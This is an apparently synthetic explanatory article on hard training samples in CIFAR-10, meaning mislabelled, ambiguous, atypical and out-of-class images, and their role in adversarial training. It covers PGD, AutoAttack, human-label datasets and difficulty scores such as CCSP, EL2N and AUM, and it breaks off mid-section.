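# Hard training samples: mislabelled, ambiguous and atypical images, and their effect on training

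## Classifiers, labels and training against small perturbations

In machine learning, a hard training sample is a training image that a classifier fits late, with high loss, or only by memorising it. A classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. It learns to do this from a training set, a collection of labelled images. Most images in a good training set clearly show what their labels name, but a minority may have the wrong label, show something people disagree about, or resemble nothing else in their class. These images may do disproportionate harm, and the concern is greatest for adversarial training, the main method for making classifiers withstand small malicious changes to their input.

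Some images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs used in much of this research, are hard even for people to label. *A Data-Centric Approach for Improving Adversarial Training* (Azizmalayeri, Zarei and colleagues, 2023) includes several examples. Suppose a blurry image shows a brown body and some legs against green, and its label is "deer", but a second viewer would just as reasonably answer "horse". The training algorithm receives only the pixels and the label, and it adjusts the classifier until it answers "deer" for that image. Under adversarial training, the classifier must also answer "deer" for every image that differs from the original by a few brightness levels per pixel, including any that look slightly more like a horse.

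### From pixels to a loss

CIFAR-10, which Alex Krizhevsky described in 2009, contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It is split into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) and many other recent papers still start from this split. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers and can be treated as a point in 3,072-dimensional space.

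A neural network turns that point into ten scores, z₁ to z₁₀, one per class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The results are all positive and sum to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. Halfway through training, the blurred animal might get 0.45 for deer, 0.40 for horse and the remaining 0.15 spread over the other eight classes.

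Training usually measures the network's error on an image with the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the recorded label y. The loss is about 0.01 when p_y is 0.99, 0.80 when it is 0.45, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of the labelled class is p_y − 1, so its magnitude is only 0.01 for an image with p_y = 0.99, but 0.55 for the blurred animal. Easy images therefore contribute less to the training signal as the network fits them, and hard images make up a growing share of it. The loss uses only the recorded label, so it does not take into account that half the viewers would have said "horse".

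The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. A sample's margin is its distance from that boundary, and is negative when the network misclassifies the sample. Distance here usually means the largest change in any single pixel value. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers on training data and robustness, lists this as the L∞ metric. If an image has a margin of 3/255, shifting each pixel value by about three brightness levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255 can change the prediction. In ordinary training, the network fits a mislabelled image as soon as its margin rises above zero.

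### Training on the worst nearby image

Ordinary training leaves nearly all margins tiny. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by how well they resist attack, includes one ordinarily trained network for comparison. It classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly (its clean accuracy), but its robust accuracy is 0.0%. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when a stated attack can alter each image within its epsilon-ball, the set of all inputs within distance epsilon of the image. On CIFAR-10, epsilon is usually 8/255, or eight brightness levels, a change that people seldom notice. The attack therefore found a misclassified input within that distance of every test image.

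Adversarial training tries to push the boundary out of these balls. Azizmalayeri and colleagues write its objective in the standard form:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ_i max L(f_θ(x_i′), y_i), with the maximum over all x_i′ such that ‖x_i′ − x_i‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ is the network's parameters, f_θ the network, n the number of training images and x_i′ an altered version of image x_i. The inner maximum finds the altered version inside the ball with the highest loss, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to lower the average of these losses. When ε is zero, this is ordinary training. With ε at 8/255, the label y_i applies to every point in the ball instead of only to x_i, so the network has fitted an image only once the image's margin exceeds ε.

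Because each pixel value may move independently, the "ball" is really a cube in 3,072 dimensions, with 2³⁰⁷² corners. No computer can search it exhaustively. The standard substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs towards a high loss in small steps:

δ_t = proj( δ_{t−1} + α · sign(∇L(f_θ(x + δ_{t−1}), y)) )

The perturbation δ starts at a random point in the cube. At each step, the algorithm holds the network fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. It keeps only the sign of each entry, which shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss, and moves every value by the same amount α in that direction. Discarding the sizes makes sense because the cube limits each value separately to a change of 8/255, so changing one value less does not let another change more. Projection then clips any value that has left the cube back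 to the nearest limit. A pixel value that starts 3 levels above the original and moves up by 2 at each step goes to 5, then 7, then 9, which projection cuts back to 8.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues use ten steps and set α to 2.5 times epsilon divided by the number of steps, or 2/255. Opposite walls of the cube are 16 levels apart, so ten steps of 2 can move any value from one wall to the other. After the tenth step, the training algorithm computes the loss on the altered image with the original label and updates the network. It then repeats the search for the next batch, because the network has changed and an old perturbation may no longer raise the loss much. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, one iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

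Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a related architecture, and found that the adversarially trained models' clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on average.

### Robust accuracy and the attack behind it

Strictly, robust accuracy is the fraction of test images for which no perturbation in the ball produces a wrong answer. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that any measured value is an upper bound on this quantity. An attack that fails on an image may have missed a perturbation that a better attack would find. A weak attack therefore makes the model look more robust than it is, and a robust accuracy reported without the name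 of its attack is of little use.

The differences between attacks are large enough to hide the effects that researchers argue over. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one training method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 reaches 51.31% accuracy under fifty-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the attacks as two versions of Auto-PGD, FAB and Square. The first version of Auto-PGD raises the loss in any direction, while the second targets particular wrong classes with a different loss function. FAB also targets particular classes and follows the gradient of the difference between the network's outputs. Square uses only the network's outputs,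 without gradients. The same paper's results for a face-recognition network with a privacy defence show the value of combining the attacks. The network classified 88.8% of the test images correctly under Square alone and 0.9% under the first version of Auto-PGD, and it classified no image correctly under all four.

Even AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of an unusual design. RobustBench lists MeanSparse, an operator that filters small variations out of a trained network's internal features, at 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. The robust accuracy of a network built around a differential equation falls from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attack also uses perturbations computed on the model it was derived from. Bunzel still names MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model, based on the 75.28% figure. Randomised networks are also hard to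 evaluate because their answers vary between runs. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% for such a network under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, but warn that the leaderboard's figures are not a matched comparison.

In April 2026, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in RobustBench was 73.71% with the adapted attacks included, for a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack for a model that is not on the leaderboard.

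Perfect accuracy on attacked images is probably out of reach, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. In a small study with human viewers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this was true of about 10% of attacked test images. An epsilon-ball of 8/255 can therefore contain images that people would assign to another class, even when the image at its centre is correctly labelled.

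Most experiments on hard samples use much smaller networks than the top-scoring models, and their scores are correspondingly lower. The baseline in Azizmalayeri and colleagues' 2023 paper, an 18-layer network, reached 84.30% clean and 48.42% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy for networks of that size has risen little since. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for its own 18-layer network, less than half a point above the strongest earlier fast method. The two robust accuracies are not strictly comparable, because Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe PGD as the standard attack for training and evaluation and give no AutoAttack results.

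### The claim about hard samples

Azizmalayeri and colleagues (2023) define hard training samples as those that lie close to the decision boundaries or outside the distributions of the training classes, and name labelling errors and conceptual ambiguity among the causes. They argue that forcing a model to learn such samples can reduce its ability to generalise to test images. In their view, adversarial training makes this worse because the model must learn an epsilon-ball around each of these samples, which raises the risk of overfitting or "mixed-up decision boundaries". They conclude that it may be better to avoid these samples in training.

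The argument has some intuitive appeal. A mislabelled image surrounded by images of horses does little harm if the network has to fit the wrong label only at a single point. Fitting it throughout a cube 16 levels wide can do more harm, because neighbouring horses may fall inside the cube or have cubes that overlap it. Adversarial training is also known to overfit. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls as training continues. Xiong and colleagues include mislabelled samples among the dataset properties that affect robust accuracy.

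However, this definition depends on the network and the stage of training, because both determine where the decision boundary lies. The 2023 paper itself notes that the samples a model struggles with change during training. Closeness to the boundary also hardly distinguishes between samples for an ordinarily trained network, since the one on the leaderboard has a boundary within 8/255 of every test image it classifies correctly. A network can also be very confident about images that belong to no class, so lying outside the class distributions does not imply lying near a boundary. Salvatore and colleagues adjusted random noise until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for natural images of a class.

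Azizmalayeri and colleagues assert this mechanism more than they test it. As partial support, they cite several successful variants of adversarial training that give some images a smaller epsilon or a lower weight, and interpret these as ways of limiting the influence of hard samples. This is suggestive, but the same methods also change other things about training, so their success does not isolate the cause.

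In the one direct experiment, which was small, the researchers took 50 images from CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with a hundred classes, using only classes that CIFAR-10 lacks. They gave each image a random CIFAR-10 label and added it to the training set. After 50 passes through the data, the model classified 40 of the 50 according to their random labels. So a network can fit out-of-distribution samples even when they make up only a thousandth of its training data. The experiment doesn't show whether fitting them makes the network fit other images less well, because the paper reports neither the robust accuracy of the same network without the 50 images nor any change in the margins of the samples around them. The paper's remaining experiments remove the images that score as hardest, or train on them without perturbation, and compare overall accuracy. They test whether these changes help, but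 any improvement could have a different cause from the one the paper proposes.

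## Why some CIFAR-10 images are hard

Azizmalayeri and colleagues group labelling errors, ambiguous pictures and out-of-class images together because all of them are hard for a network. They are hard for different reasons. A picture of a cat may be labelled "dog". A brown smudge on green may look like a deer to some people and a horse to others. A correctly labelled dog may look unlike any other dog in the training set, and a picture of a mushroom belongs to none of the ten classes. Correcting the label would make the cat easy to learn, but the smudge would need a higher resolution, the unusual dog would need similar dogs in the training set, and the mushroom would need a new class.

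### Wrong labels

According to the summary in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), CIFAR-10's makers searched the internet for the name of each class, and human labellers then removed the pictures that did not match. The makers wanted one prominent object per picture, which could be partly hidden if the labeller could still identify it. On this account, labellers only had to decide whether a picture returned for "cat" could stay, not which of the ten classes it belonged to, so a wrong label is a bad search result that a labeller failed to remove. Such mistakes probably follow a pattern, since a search for "cat" is more likely to return a dog than a ship.

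Northcutt and colleagues used a network to pick out likely label errors, which avoided checking all 10,000 test images by hand. They trained it on the training set, tuned it further on part of the test set, and recorded its predictions for the remaining test images. They repeated the tuning with different parts held out until every test image had a prediction. They used these predictions to estimate how many test labels were wrong, then flagged that many images, 275 in total, choosing those where the probability of the recorded label fell furthest below that of the most likely alternative.

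Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then reviewed each suspect image. They could choose the recorded label, the label the network predicted, both or neither, and they saw clear examples of the two classes for comparison. The researchers counted an image as an error if fewer than three of the five workers accepted the recorded label. There were 54 such images, or 0.54% of the test set.

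For 18 of the 54 images, most workers chose the label the network predicted, and for another four, most chose neither label. The remaining 32 had no majority for any answer. A split of two votes for the recorded label, two for the alternative and one for neither would put an image in this group. A majority therefore agreed on a different answer for only 22 test images, or 0.22% of the test set. For the other 221 flagged images, at least three of the five workers chose the recorded label, so about four in five flags were false alarms.

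The count is also a lower bound, because nobody checked the 9,725 images that the network had not flagged. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged images from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they judged 16% to be mislabelled. That rate can't apply to CIFAR-10, whose few classes are much easier to tell apart, but it shows that this kind of screening misses errors. The number of classes seems to matter a great deal. CIFAR-100 was collected the same way and has a test set of the same size, but the same audit found 585 errors in it, more than ten times as many.

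Adversarial training uses the training set, for which there is less evidence about label errors. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) manually inspected the training images that adversarially trained networks had misclassified and found several with wrong labels. Because they searched only those images, their results cannot give an overall error rate. If the training labels are as accurate as the test labels, the audit's percentages imply about 270 errors among the 50,000 training images, about 110 of them clear-cut.

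Results on the 18 test images with an agreed correction hint that the training set contains similar mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues ran 13 existing CIFAR-10 networks on these images. GoogLeNet gave the wrong recorded label for 10 of them and the corrected label for 7, while VGG-11 gave the wrong label for 5 and the corrected one for 12. The networks had learned from the training images alone, so GoogLeNet could not have memorised the wrong test labels. It may have learned a systematic error from the training labels and repeated it. However, the gap between the two networks is only five images, and the researchers do not settle on a cause.

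### Images that divide human viewers

Northcutt and colleagues asked people only about images that a network had already flagged. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected judgements on the whole test set and published them as CIFAR-10H. Each participant classified 200 images, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten labels whose positions were shuffled. The researchers asked participants to be quick and accurate but set no time limit. They ran an attention check every 20 trials, using an obvious image, and dropped the 14 of 2,571 participants who scored below 75% on these checks. That left 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image.

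About 30% of the images accounted for most of the disagreement. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compares the human votes in CIFAR-10H with the original labels and gives each test image an uncertainty score. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, which suggests that the original labels mostly match what people see.

CIFAR-10N covers the training set, with fewer votes per image. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that three different Mechanical Turk workers relabelled each of the 50,000 images, and all three agreed on 60.27% of them. The researchers split the answers into three sets with one label per image, each of which differs from the original labels on about 18% of images. They also made a majority-vote set, which has much less noise, and a deliberately bad set, which uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave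 one. The bad set must be wrong on at least the 39.73% of images where the workers disagreed, because two different answers cannot both match the original label.

A single CIFAR-10N worker therefore matched the original label about 82% of the time, while the ordinarily trained network on the RobustBench leaderboard matches it 94.78% of the time. This gap doesn't show that the network sees better than people do, because it learned from 50,000 labels produced by the same process as the test labels and would have picked up the labellers' habits along with their knowledge. The workers may also have been careless. If each worker had erred on a random 18% of images, all three would have been right on 0.82³, or about 55%, of them. The actual share of unanimous images is only slightly higher, so many of the errors seem to be slips that could have happened on almost any image, and the 82% is better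 read as the accuracy of one hurried worker than as a limit on human vision.

CIFAR-10N has only three votes per training image, too few to judge reliably whether a particular image is ambiguous. Suppose 80% of people would call an image a deer and the rest would call it a horse. Three random viewers would still all agree slightly more than half the time. Conversely, if people mislabel a perfectly clear image 5% of the time, at least one of three viewers will get it wrong in about 14% of cases. The 51 votes per image in CIFAR-10H are far more informative, with a standard error of at most 0.07 on the share of votes for any class, but they cover only test images, not the training images that might do harm.

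Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others. Peterson and colleagues expect people to mix up dogs and cats more often than dogs and cars, and they tested how well such class-level patterns explain people's votes on individual images. They continued training already trained networks on different kinds of label, then measured the cross-entropy between the networks' predictions and the human votes on images held out from this training, where a lower value means a closer match. One network, DenseNet, scored 0.59 after further training on the original labels, 0.39 when each image was labelled with the average vote for its class, and 0.32 when each image was labelled with its own votes. The votes on an individual image therefore carry useful information beyond which classes people tend to confuse.

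Much of the drop from 0.59 to 0.39 may come from making the network less confident in general. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and uses no human votes, brought the same network to 0.36. The difference between 0.39 and 0.32 is better evidence that ambiguity is a property of individual images, since both versions used human votes.

### From a split vote to a soft label

A soft label gives a probability for each class in place of a single class. Suppose 51 people classify a blurred animal, and 30 answer "deer", 18 "horse" and 3 "dog". Dividing by 51 gives a soft label of 0.59 for deer, 0.35 for horse, 0.06 for dog and zero for the other seven classes. Entropy measures how divided the vote is:

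H = −Σ_c q_c log q_c

Here q_c is the share of votes for class c, and classes without votes contribute nothing. The three remaining terms are 0.31, 0.37 and 0.17, so the entropy is 0.85. A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, and one differing vote out of 51 raises it to 0.10. An even split gives 0.69 between two classes and 2.30 among all ten.

With soft labels, the cross-entropy loss becomes −Σ_c q_c log p_c, and its derivative with respect to the score of class c is p_c − q_c. When the network's probabilities match the votes, every derivative is zero, so this image no longer contributes to the gradient. The loss is then at its minimum, which is the entropy of the votes, 0.85. With the single label "deer", the same probabilities would give a derivative of 0.59 − 1 = −0.41 for the deer score, so training would keep raising the network's probability for "deer" far above the share of people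 who chose it.

People disagree about labels for different reasons, which entropy does not distinguish. Sometimes the image contains too little information, because 32 by 32 pixels are too few, a bush hides half the animal, or it is unclear which of two objects to label. A sharper photograph or a different crop would settle most of these cases. In other cases everyone can see what the object is but people disagree about which class it belongs to, and more pixels would not help. For example, one viewer might label a pickup an automobile and another a truck. Peterson and colleagues had to decide such cases when they used ImageNet photographs to build a test set less similar to CIFAR-10. They counted ibexes and gazelles as deer and zebras as horses, though a strict viewer could object to all three choices.

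People probably disagree about CIFAR-10 images more often because the picture is unclear than because the meaning of the label is. Peterson and colleagues chose the dataset partly because its low resolution makes people's answers vary, and they note that people make far fewer errors on high-resolution images with clearly separate classes. Images with competing objects seem to be rare. The audit by Northcutt and colleagues found no CIFAR-10 image in which most workers saw both the recorded label and the network's suggestion, compared with 597 such images in ImageNet. None of this measures the two causes of disagreement directly, since a vote for "truck" doesn't record the voter's reasons.

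### Correct labels on unusual images

An image that people find easy can also be hard for a network. Northcutt and colleagues show an airplane photographed from the pilot's seat, with a runway and grass ahead and only part of the nose in view. The network flagged the label as a likely error, but human reviewers confirmed the label. The picture shows no wings, tail or sky, which help identify most airplanes. The example may not come from CIFAR-10, since the audit covered several image collections, but the same problem can occur in any class whose members vary in appearance.

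Sanyal and colleagues looked for unusual images in CIFAR-10. They started with test images that an adversarially trained network misclassified and an ordinarily trained one classified correctly. For each, they searched for a training image that looked nearly identical and had the same pattern of results. They found several such pairs, and the training images in them looked very different from the rest of the training set. They call these small clusters rare sub-populations, and give a special kind of cat as an example. Because the test set contains some of the same rare types, an ordinary network can benefit from memorising the few training examples of each type.

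Whether an image is atypical depends on the other images in the training set. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and a hairless cat would be atypical if only three of the cat images showed one. Adding 500 more images of hairless cats would make it typical, but adding images would not correct a wrong label.

Unusual images may make up a large part of the hard images. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) ranked CIFAR-10's training images by their average loss over the whole of training and showed samples of the easiest and hardest images in each class. The easiest images looked very similar, while the hardest were much more varied, and only some of the hardest were ambiguous or mislabelled. This fits the idea that many hard images are merely unusual, since there are many more ways to differ from the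 typical frog than to resemble it. However, this evidence comes from looking at samples, and the researchers did not count how many hard images were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled.

### Images that belong to no class

The clearest out-of-distribution samples in CIFAR-10 are the 50 CIFAR-100 images that Azizmalayeri and colleagues added to it. These do not show how many such images the original dataset contained. There are probably few, because the labellers' main task was to remove images that did not match the search term.

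Northcutt and colleagues' audit gives a rough indication of how many test images belong to none of the ten classes. For each of four flagged images, most workers said that neither the recorded label nor the network's suggested label applied. Even these four may belong to one of the other eight classes, which the workers were not shown. For example, a worker choosing between "deer" and "dog" for a picture of a horse would correctly answer "neither".

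People may also accept a label that is close but wrong. One ImageNet picture was labelled "tick", and the network predicted "scorpion". The workers chose "scorpion", although the animal was a camel spider, which is neither. On the ImageNet images that both experts and workers reviewed, the experts answered "neither" for 10.6% and the workers for 6.4%.

CIFAR-10H makes images that belong to none of the ten classes even harder to spot, because participants had to choose one of the ten labels. A mushroom might look ambiguous because its votes are scattered over several classes, while a wolf might look clear because all 51 of its votes are for "dog". A ten-class softmax classifier has a similar limitation, since it cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

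### Overlapping causes and conflicting remedies

These causes often occur together. A picture that belongs to no class is also mislabelled, because any of the ten labels would be wrong. The 32 test images on which workers reached no majority in Northcutt and colleagues' audit count as label errors by the audit's rule, but the disagreement also makes them ambiguous. An unusual angle can confuse people as well as networks, particularly at 32 by 32 pixels, so a bird seen from below may be both atypical and ambiguous.

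A network cannot directly tell the causes apart. A rare dog and a cat labelled "dog" both look unlike the other dogs, and both produce a high loss. But the cat should be relabelled or, failing that, removed, while the rare dog should stay in the training set, ideally with more images like it. Deleting it would leave the network with less evidence about similar dogs in the test set.

An ambiguous image may have no single correct label to switch to. A soft label would preserve the disagreement between annotators, but someone has to collect enough votes first. An out-of-class image can only be removed, unless the classifier is given an extra class for such images. The choice is harder when causes overlap. Deleting the bird seen from below would remove a confusing label but also a useful rare example, whereas a soft label would keep the example and record the uncertainty.

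Any method that treats all high-loss images the same way therefore relies on a guess about which cause is most common. Azizmalayeri and colleagues, who mostly remove such images, partly recognise this. They suggest that training on hard samples without perturbation could be useful if the labels fit the images well. When they tried it, they saw no improvement, which they attribute to the poor quality of some CIFAR-10 images. They did not sort the images by cause to check this explanation.

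### Three meanings of "near the boundary"

Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe hard samples as lying near the decision boundaries, but nearness can refer to human judgement, pixel distance or the current state of the network. An image that is near a boundary in one of these senses is often far from it in another.

An image is near the boundary of human judgement if a small change to the picture would change what most people call it. A closely split vote, like that for the blurred animal, is a sign of this. According to Peterson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 contains several such images, unlike more carefully curated datasets in which every picture is a good example of its class. This kind of nearness stays the same during training, because training a network does not change how people see the picture.

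Pixel distance is how far an image is from the nearest image of another class. It is also fixed once the dataset exists, and it can differ greatly from visual similarity. For example, shifting a photograph of a white truck by one pixel can turn a dark value at the truck's edge into a bright one. That one change puts the two versions far apart in L∞ distance, although hardly anyone would notice it. Sanyal and colleagues cite earlier work that found image classes are well separated in pixel space.

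Only the network's own boundary moves during training, so one version of Azizmalayeri and colleagues' method rescores all the training images after each pass. Liu and colleagues treat difficulty as intrinsic to the image under a given attack, and report that neither the network's architecture nor the length of training affects it much. These positions are compatible because an image's margin can rise and fall from one pass to the next while its average loss over all of training keeps roughly the same rank.

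Human and network boundaries are only loosely related. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* reports that the inputs trained classifiers get wrong have higher human uncertainty than randomly chosen test images. But a network's confidence doesn't reliably indicate how much people disagree about an image. Before any further training, Peterson and colleagues' DenseNet had a cross-entropy of 0.15 against the original labels of held-out test images and 0.61 against the human votes on them. A network's predictions can also often conflict with labels that most people accept, as they did for the 221 flagged images whose labels the workers upheld.

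The argument that hard samples harm adversarial training relies on all three meanings of "hard". Azizmalayeri and colleagues' example images are hard for people, and their method finds hard samples using the network's probabilities. But whether an epsilon-ball contains images of another class, or overlaps the balls around them, depends on pixel distance. With an epsilon of 8/255, two balls overlap only if their centres are within 16/255 of each other. A blurred animal that half of viewers call a deer and half call a horse may have no training image of a horse within that distance. If no training image of any other class is that close either, a network can label the entire ball "deer" without contradicting the labels of other training images or of the balls around them.

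## How hard samples are found

Checking 50,000 training images by hand takes a long time, so researchers usually start by using a network to compute a difficulty score for each image. They then sort the images by score and treat those beyond some cut-off as hard. Nearly all of these scores are based on a comparison between the network's output and the recorded label. They differ mainly in when the comparison happens and whether the network has already trained on the image.

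### Scores from one prediction

The main score in the 2023 paper by Azizmalayeri and colleagues is correct-class softmax probability (CCSP), the probability p_y that the network assigns to the recorded label. The images with the lowest CCSP therefore also have the highest cross-entropy loss at that moment.

Suppose a three-class network gives an image scores of 2 for bird, 1 for frog and −1 for ship. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, so the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If the image is labelled "ship", the high probability for bird and low probability for ship suggest that the label is wrong. Scores of 1.1, 1 and −1 would give probabilities of about 0.49, 0.45 and 0.06. The near-even split between bird and frog suggests that the image is ambiguous.

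CCSP alone cannot separate these two cases. If the second image were also labelled "ship", it would score 0.06, almost as low as the first. A researcher has to look at all the probabilities to tell them apart. Even when the model confidently predicts a different class, the label may still be correct, as it was for the airplane photographed from the pilot's seat.

CCSP adapts maximum softmax probability, a method for detecting out-of-distribution images that uses the largest probability and ignores the label. The original method would give the first image 0.71 whatever its label, so it could not detect a wrong label.

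Another score, the error-vector norm (EL2N), measures the distance between the network's probabilities and the recorded label:

EL2N(x, y) = E‖p − y‖₂

Here y is a vector with a 1 for the recorded class and 0 elsewhere, and E is an average over several trained networks. Since p − y is also the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, an image with a high EL2N has a strong influence on the next update. For a single network, the first image above would get these values:

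| Recorded label | CCSP | Cross-entropy loss | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.705 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Frog | 0.260 | 1.35 | 1.02 |
| Ship | 0.035 | 3.35 | 1.22 |

EL2N also depends on how the network spreads probability over the wrong classes. With ten classes and a CCSP of 0.04, an image has an EL2N of 1.36 if one wrong class receives all the remaining probability, but only 1.01 if the nine wrong classes share it equally. The score therefore ranks images that the network confidently assigns to a wrong class above images it is unsure about.

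Both scores take little compute, since they need only one pass of each image through a trained network, but they depend on how that network was trained. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images at several values of epsilon. The average EL2N of the easy images stayed small, but that of the hard images rose considerably as epsilon grew. An ordinarily trained network may therefore understate how hard an image is for adversarial training.

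### Scoring images the network has not seen

A network that has memorised a wrong label assigns it a high probability, so neither score detects the error. Azizmalayeri and colleagues added 50 CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and their network learned 40 of those labels. A network not trained on these images would match only about 5 of the labels by chance, and most of the other images would get a low CCSP.

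K-fold cross-validation avoids the problem by scoring each image with a network that did not train on it. In their "offline" version, Azizmalayeri and colleagues divide the training set into four folds of 12,500 images. They train a network on three folds, compute the CCSP of every image in the fourth, and repeat until each fold has been left out once. They then remove the lowest-scoring images, up to 600 of the 50,000 in their experiments. Each of the four networks trains on three quarters of the data, so scoring takes about as much compute as three full training runs.

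Their "online" version needs less compute. It rescores the whole training set after each epoch (one pass through the data) with the network being trained. The scores therefore follow the changing decision boundary, but the protection against memorisation is lost, because a mislabelled image no longer looks hard once the network has fitted its wrong label.

Held-out scoring exposes wrong labels, but it can also make rare, correctly labelled images look mislabelled. If a training set contains three hairless cats, the network that scores one of them has trained on at most the other two, and on neither if all three fall in the same fold. It may therefore give the correct label "cat" a very low probability.

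The consistency score extends the same idea to many networks. As Lee and colleagues describe it, this is the expected accuracy on an image of networks trained on various subsets of the data that exclude the image:

C(x, y) = E_S[ 1(f_S(x) = y) ], over subsets S that do not contain x

The indicator 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If 40 networks are trained without an image and 10 of them predict its label, its consistency score is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.07. K-fold scoring uses only one network per image, so an unlucky training run can affect the result more. The consistency score is a better estimate, but it requires many more training runs.

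Confident learning, the method behind Northcutt and colleagues' audit, uses held-out probabilities to estimate how many labels are wrong. Each class's threshold is the average probability the network gives that class across the images labelled with it. The method counts an image labelled "ship" as a likely bird if its probability for "bird" reaches the bird threshold. If an image reaches several thresholds, the method counts it under the most probable of those classes. In the example above, a bird probability of 0.71 would be enough if the threshold were 0.65, but not if it were 0.9. The number of images counted under a class other than their recorded one gives an estimate of the label errors. The researcher doesn't have to guess a cut-off, and the thresholds allow for classes on which the network is less confident.

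Held-out scores miss label errors that the network itself reproduces. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested 19 classifiers on the CIFAR-10 test set and counted a label as wrong if the most common human vote in CIFAR-10H was for another class. By this criterion, 0.8% of images were mislabelled, and the median classifier still predicted the recorded label for 53% of them. Some of these may be close votes rather than clear errors, but the result also fits the earlier suggestion that networks learn systematic mistakes from the training labels.

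### Scores from the whole of training

Researchers can also find hard samples by tracking how the network learns each image. Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones. *Learning from Noisy Labels via Dynamic Loss Thresholding* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2021) shows this on CIFAR-10 with random label noise on half the images. Mislabelled images have much higher losses than the others early in training, but similar losses by the end. A score averaged over all epochs preserves the early difference.

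Liu and colleagues rank images by such an average, L̄, which they compute on the perturbed images of adversarial training:

d(x) = P( L̄(x) < L̄(x̃) ) + ½ P( L̄(x) = L̄(x̃) )

Here x̃ is a randomly chosen image from the same training set. If 45,000 of the 50,000 images have a higher average loss than x, then d(x) is about 0.9. The hardest image scores close to 0 and the easiest close to 1. Adversarial training already computes these losses, so the only extra step is to store a running total for each image, although the ranking isn't complete until the run ends. Because d is a rank, it doesn't measure how hard an image is in absolute terms, and some images would score close to 0 even in a perfectly labelled dataset of clear photographs.

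A simpler alternative is to count mistakes. Lee and colleagues add up the 0-1 loss, which is 1 in every epoch in which the network misclassifies the image and 0 otherwise. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, use the share of epochs in which the network classifies the perturbed image correctly, and call it learning stability:

s(x) = (1/T) Σ_t 1( f_t(x + δ_t) = y )

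T is the number of epochs and f_t is the network at epoch t. On the same inputs, the two scores rank the images in reverse order of each other. Dong and colleagues found that the values varied a great deal between set-ups, but the order of the images was consistent across random starting points, training lengths, adversarial training methods and network architectures. This supports using such scores to compare images within a dataset, but not applying one fixed threshold to every network.

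In *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024), a forgetting event occurs whenever the network misclassifies an image that it classified correctly at the previous check. Suppose that, over eight epochs, the network misclassifies one image in only the first three and another in only the first, third and sixth. Both have an accumulated 0-1 loss of 3, but the first has no forgetting events and the second has two. An image the network never learns also has none, so the count needs a special rule to keep the hardest images from looking like the easiest.

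The area under the margin (AUM) also records how strongly the network disagrees. It averages the gap between the labelled class's score and the highest other score over all epochs:

AUM(x, y) = (1/T) Σ_t [ z_y(t) − max_{j≠y} z_j(t) ]

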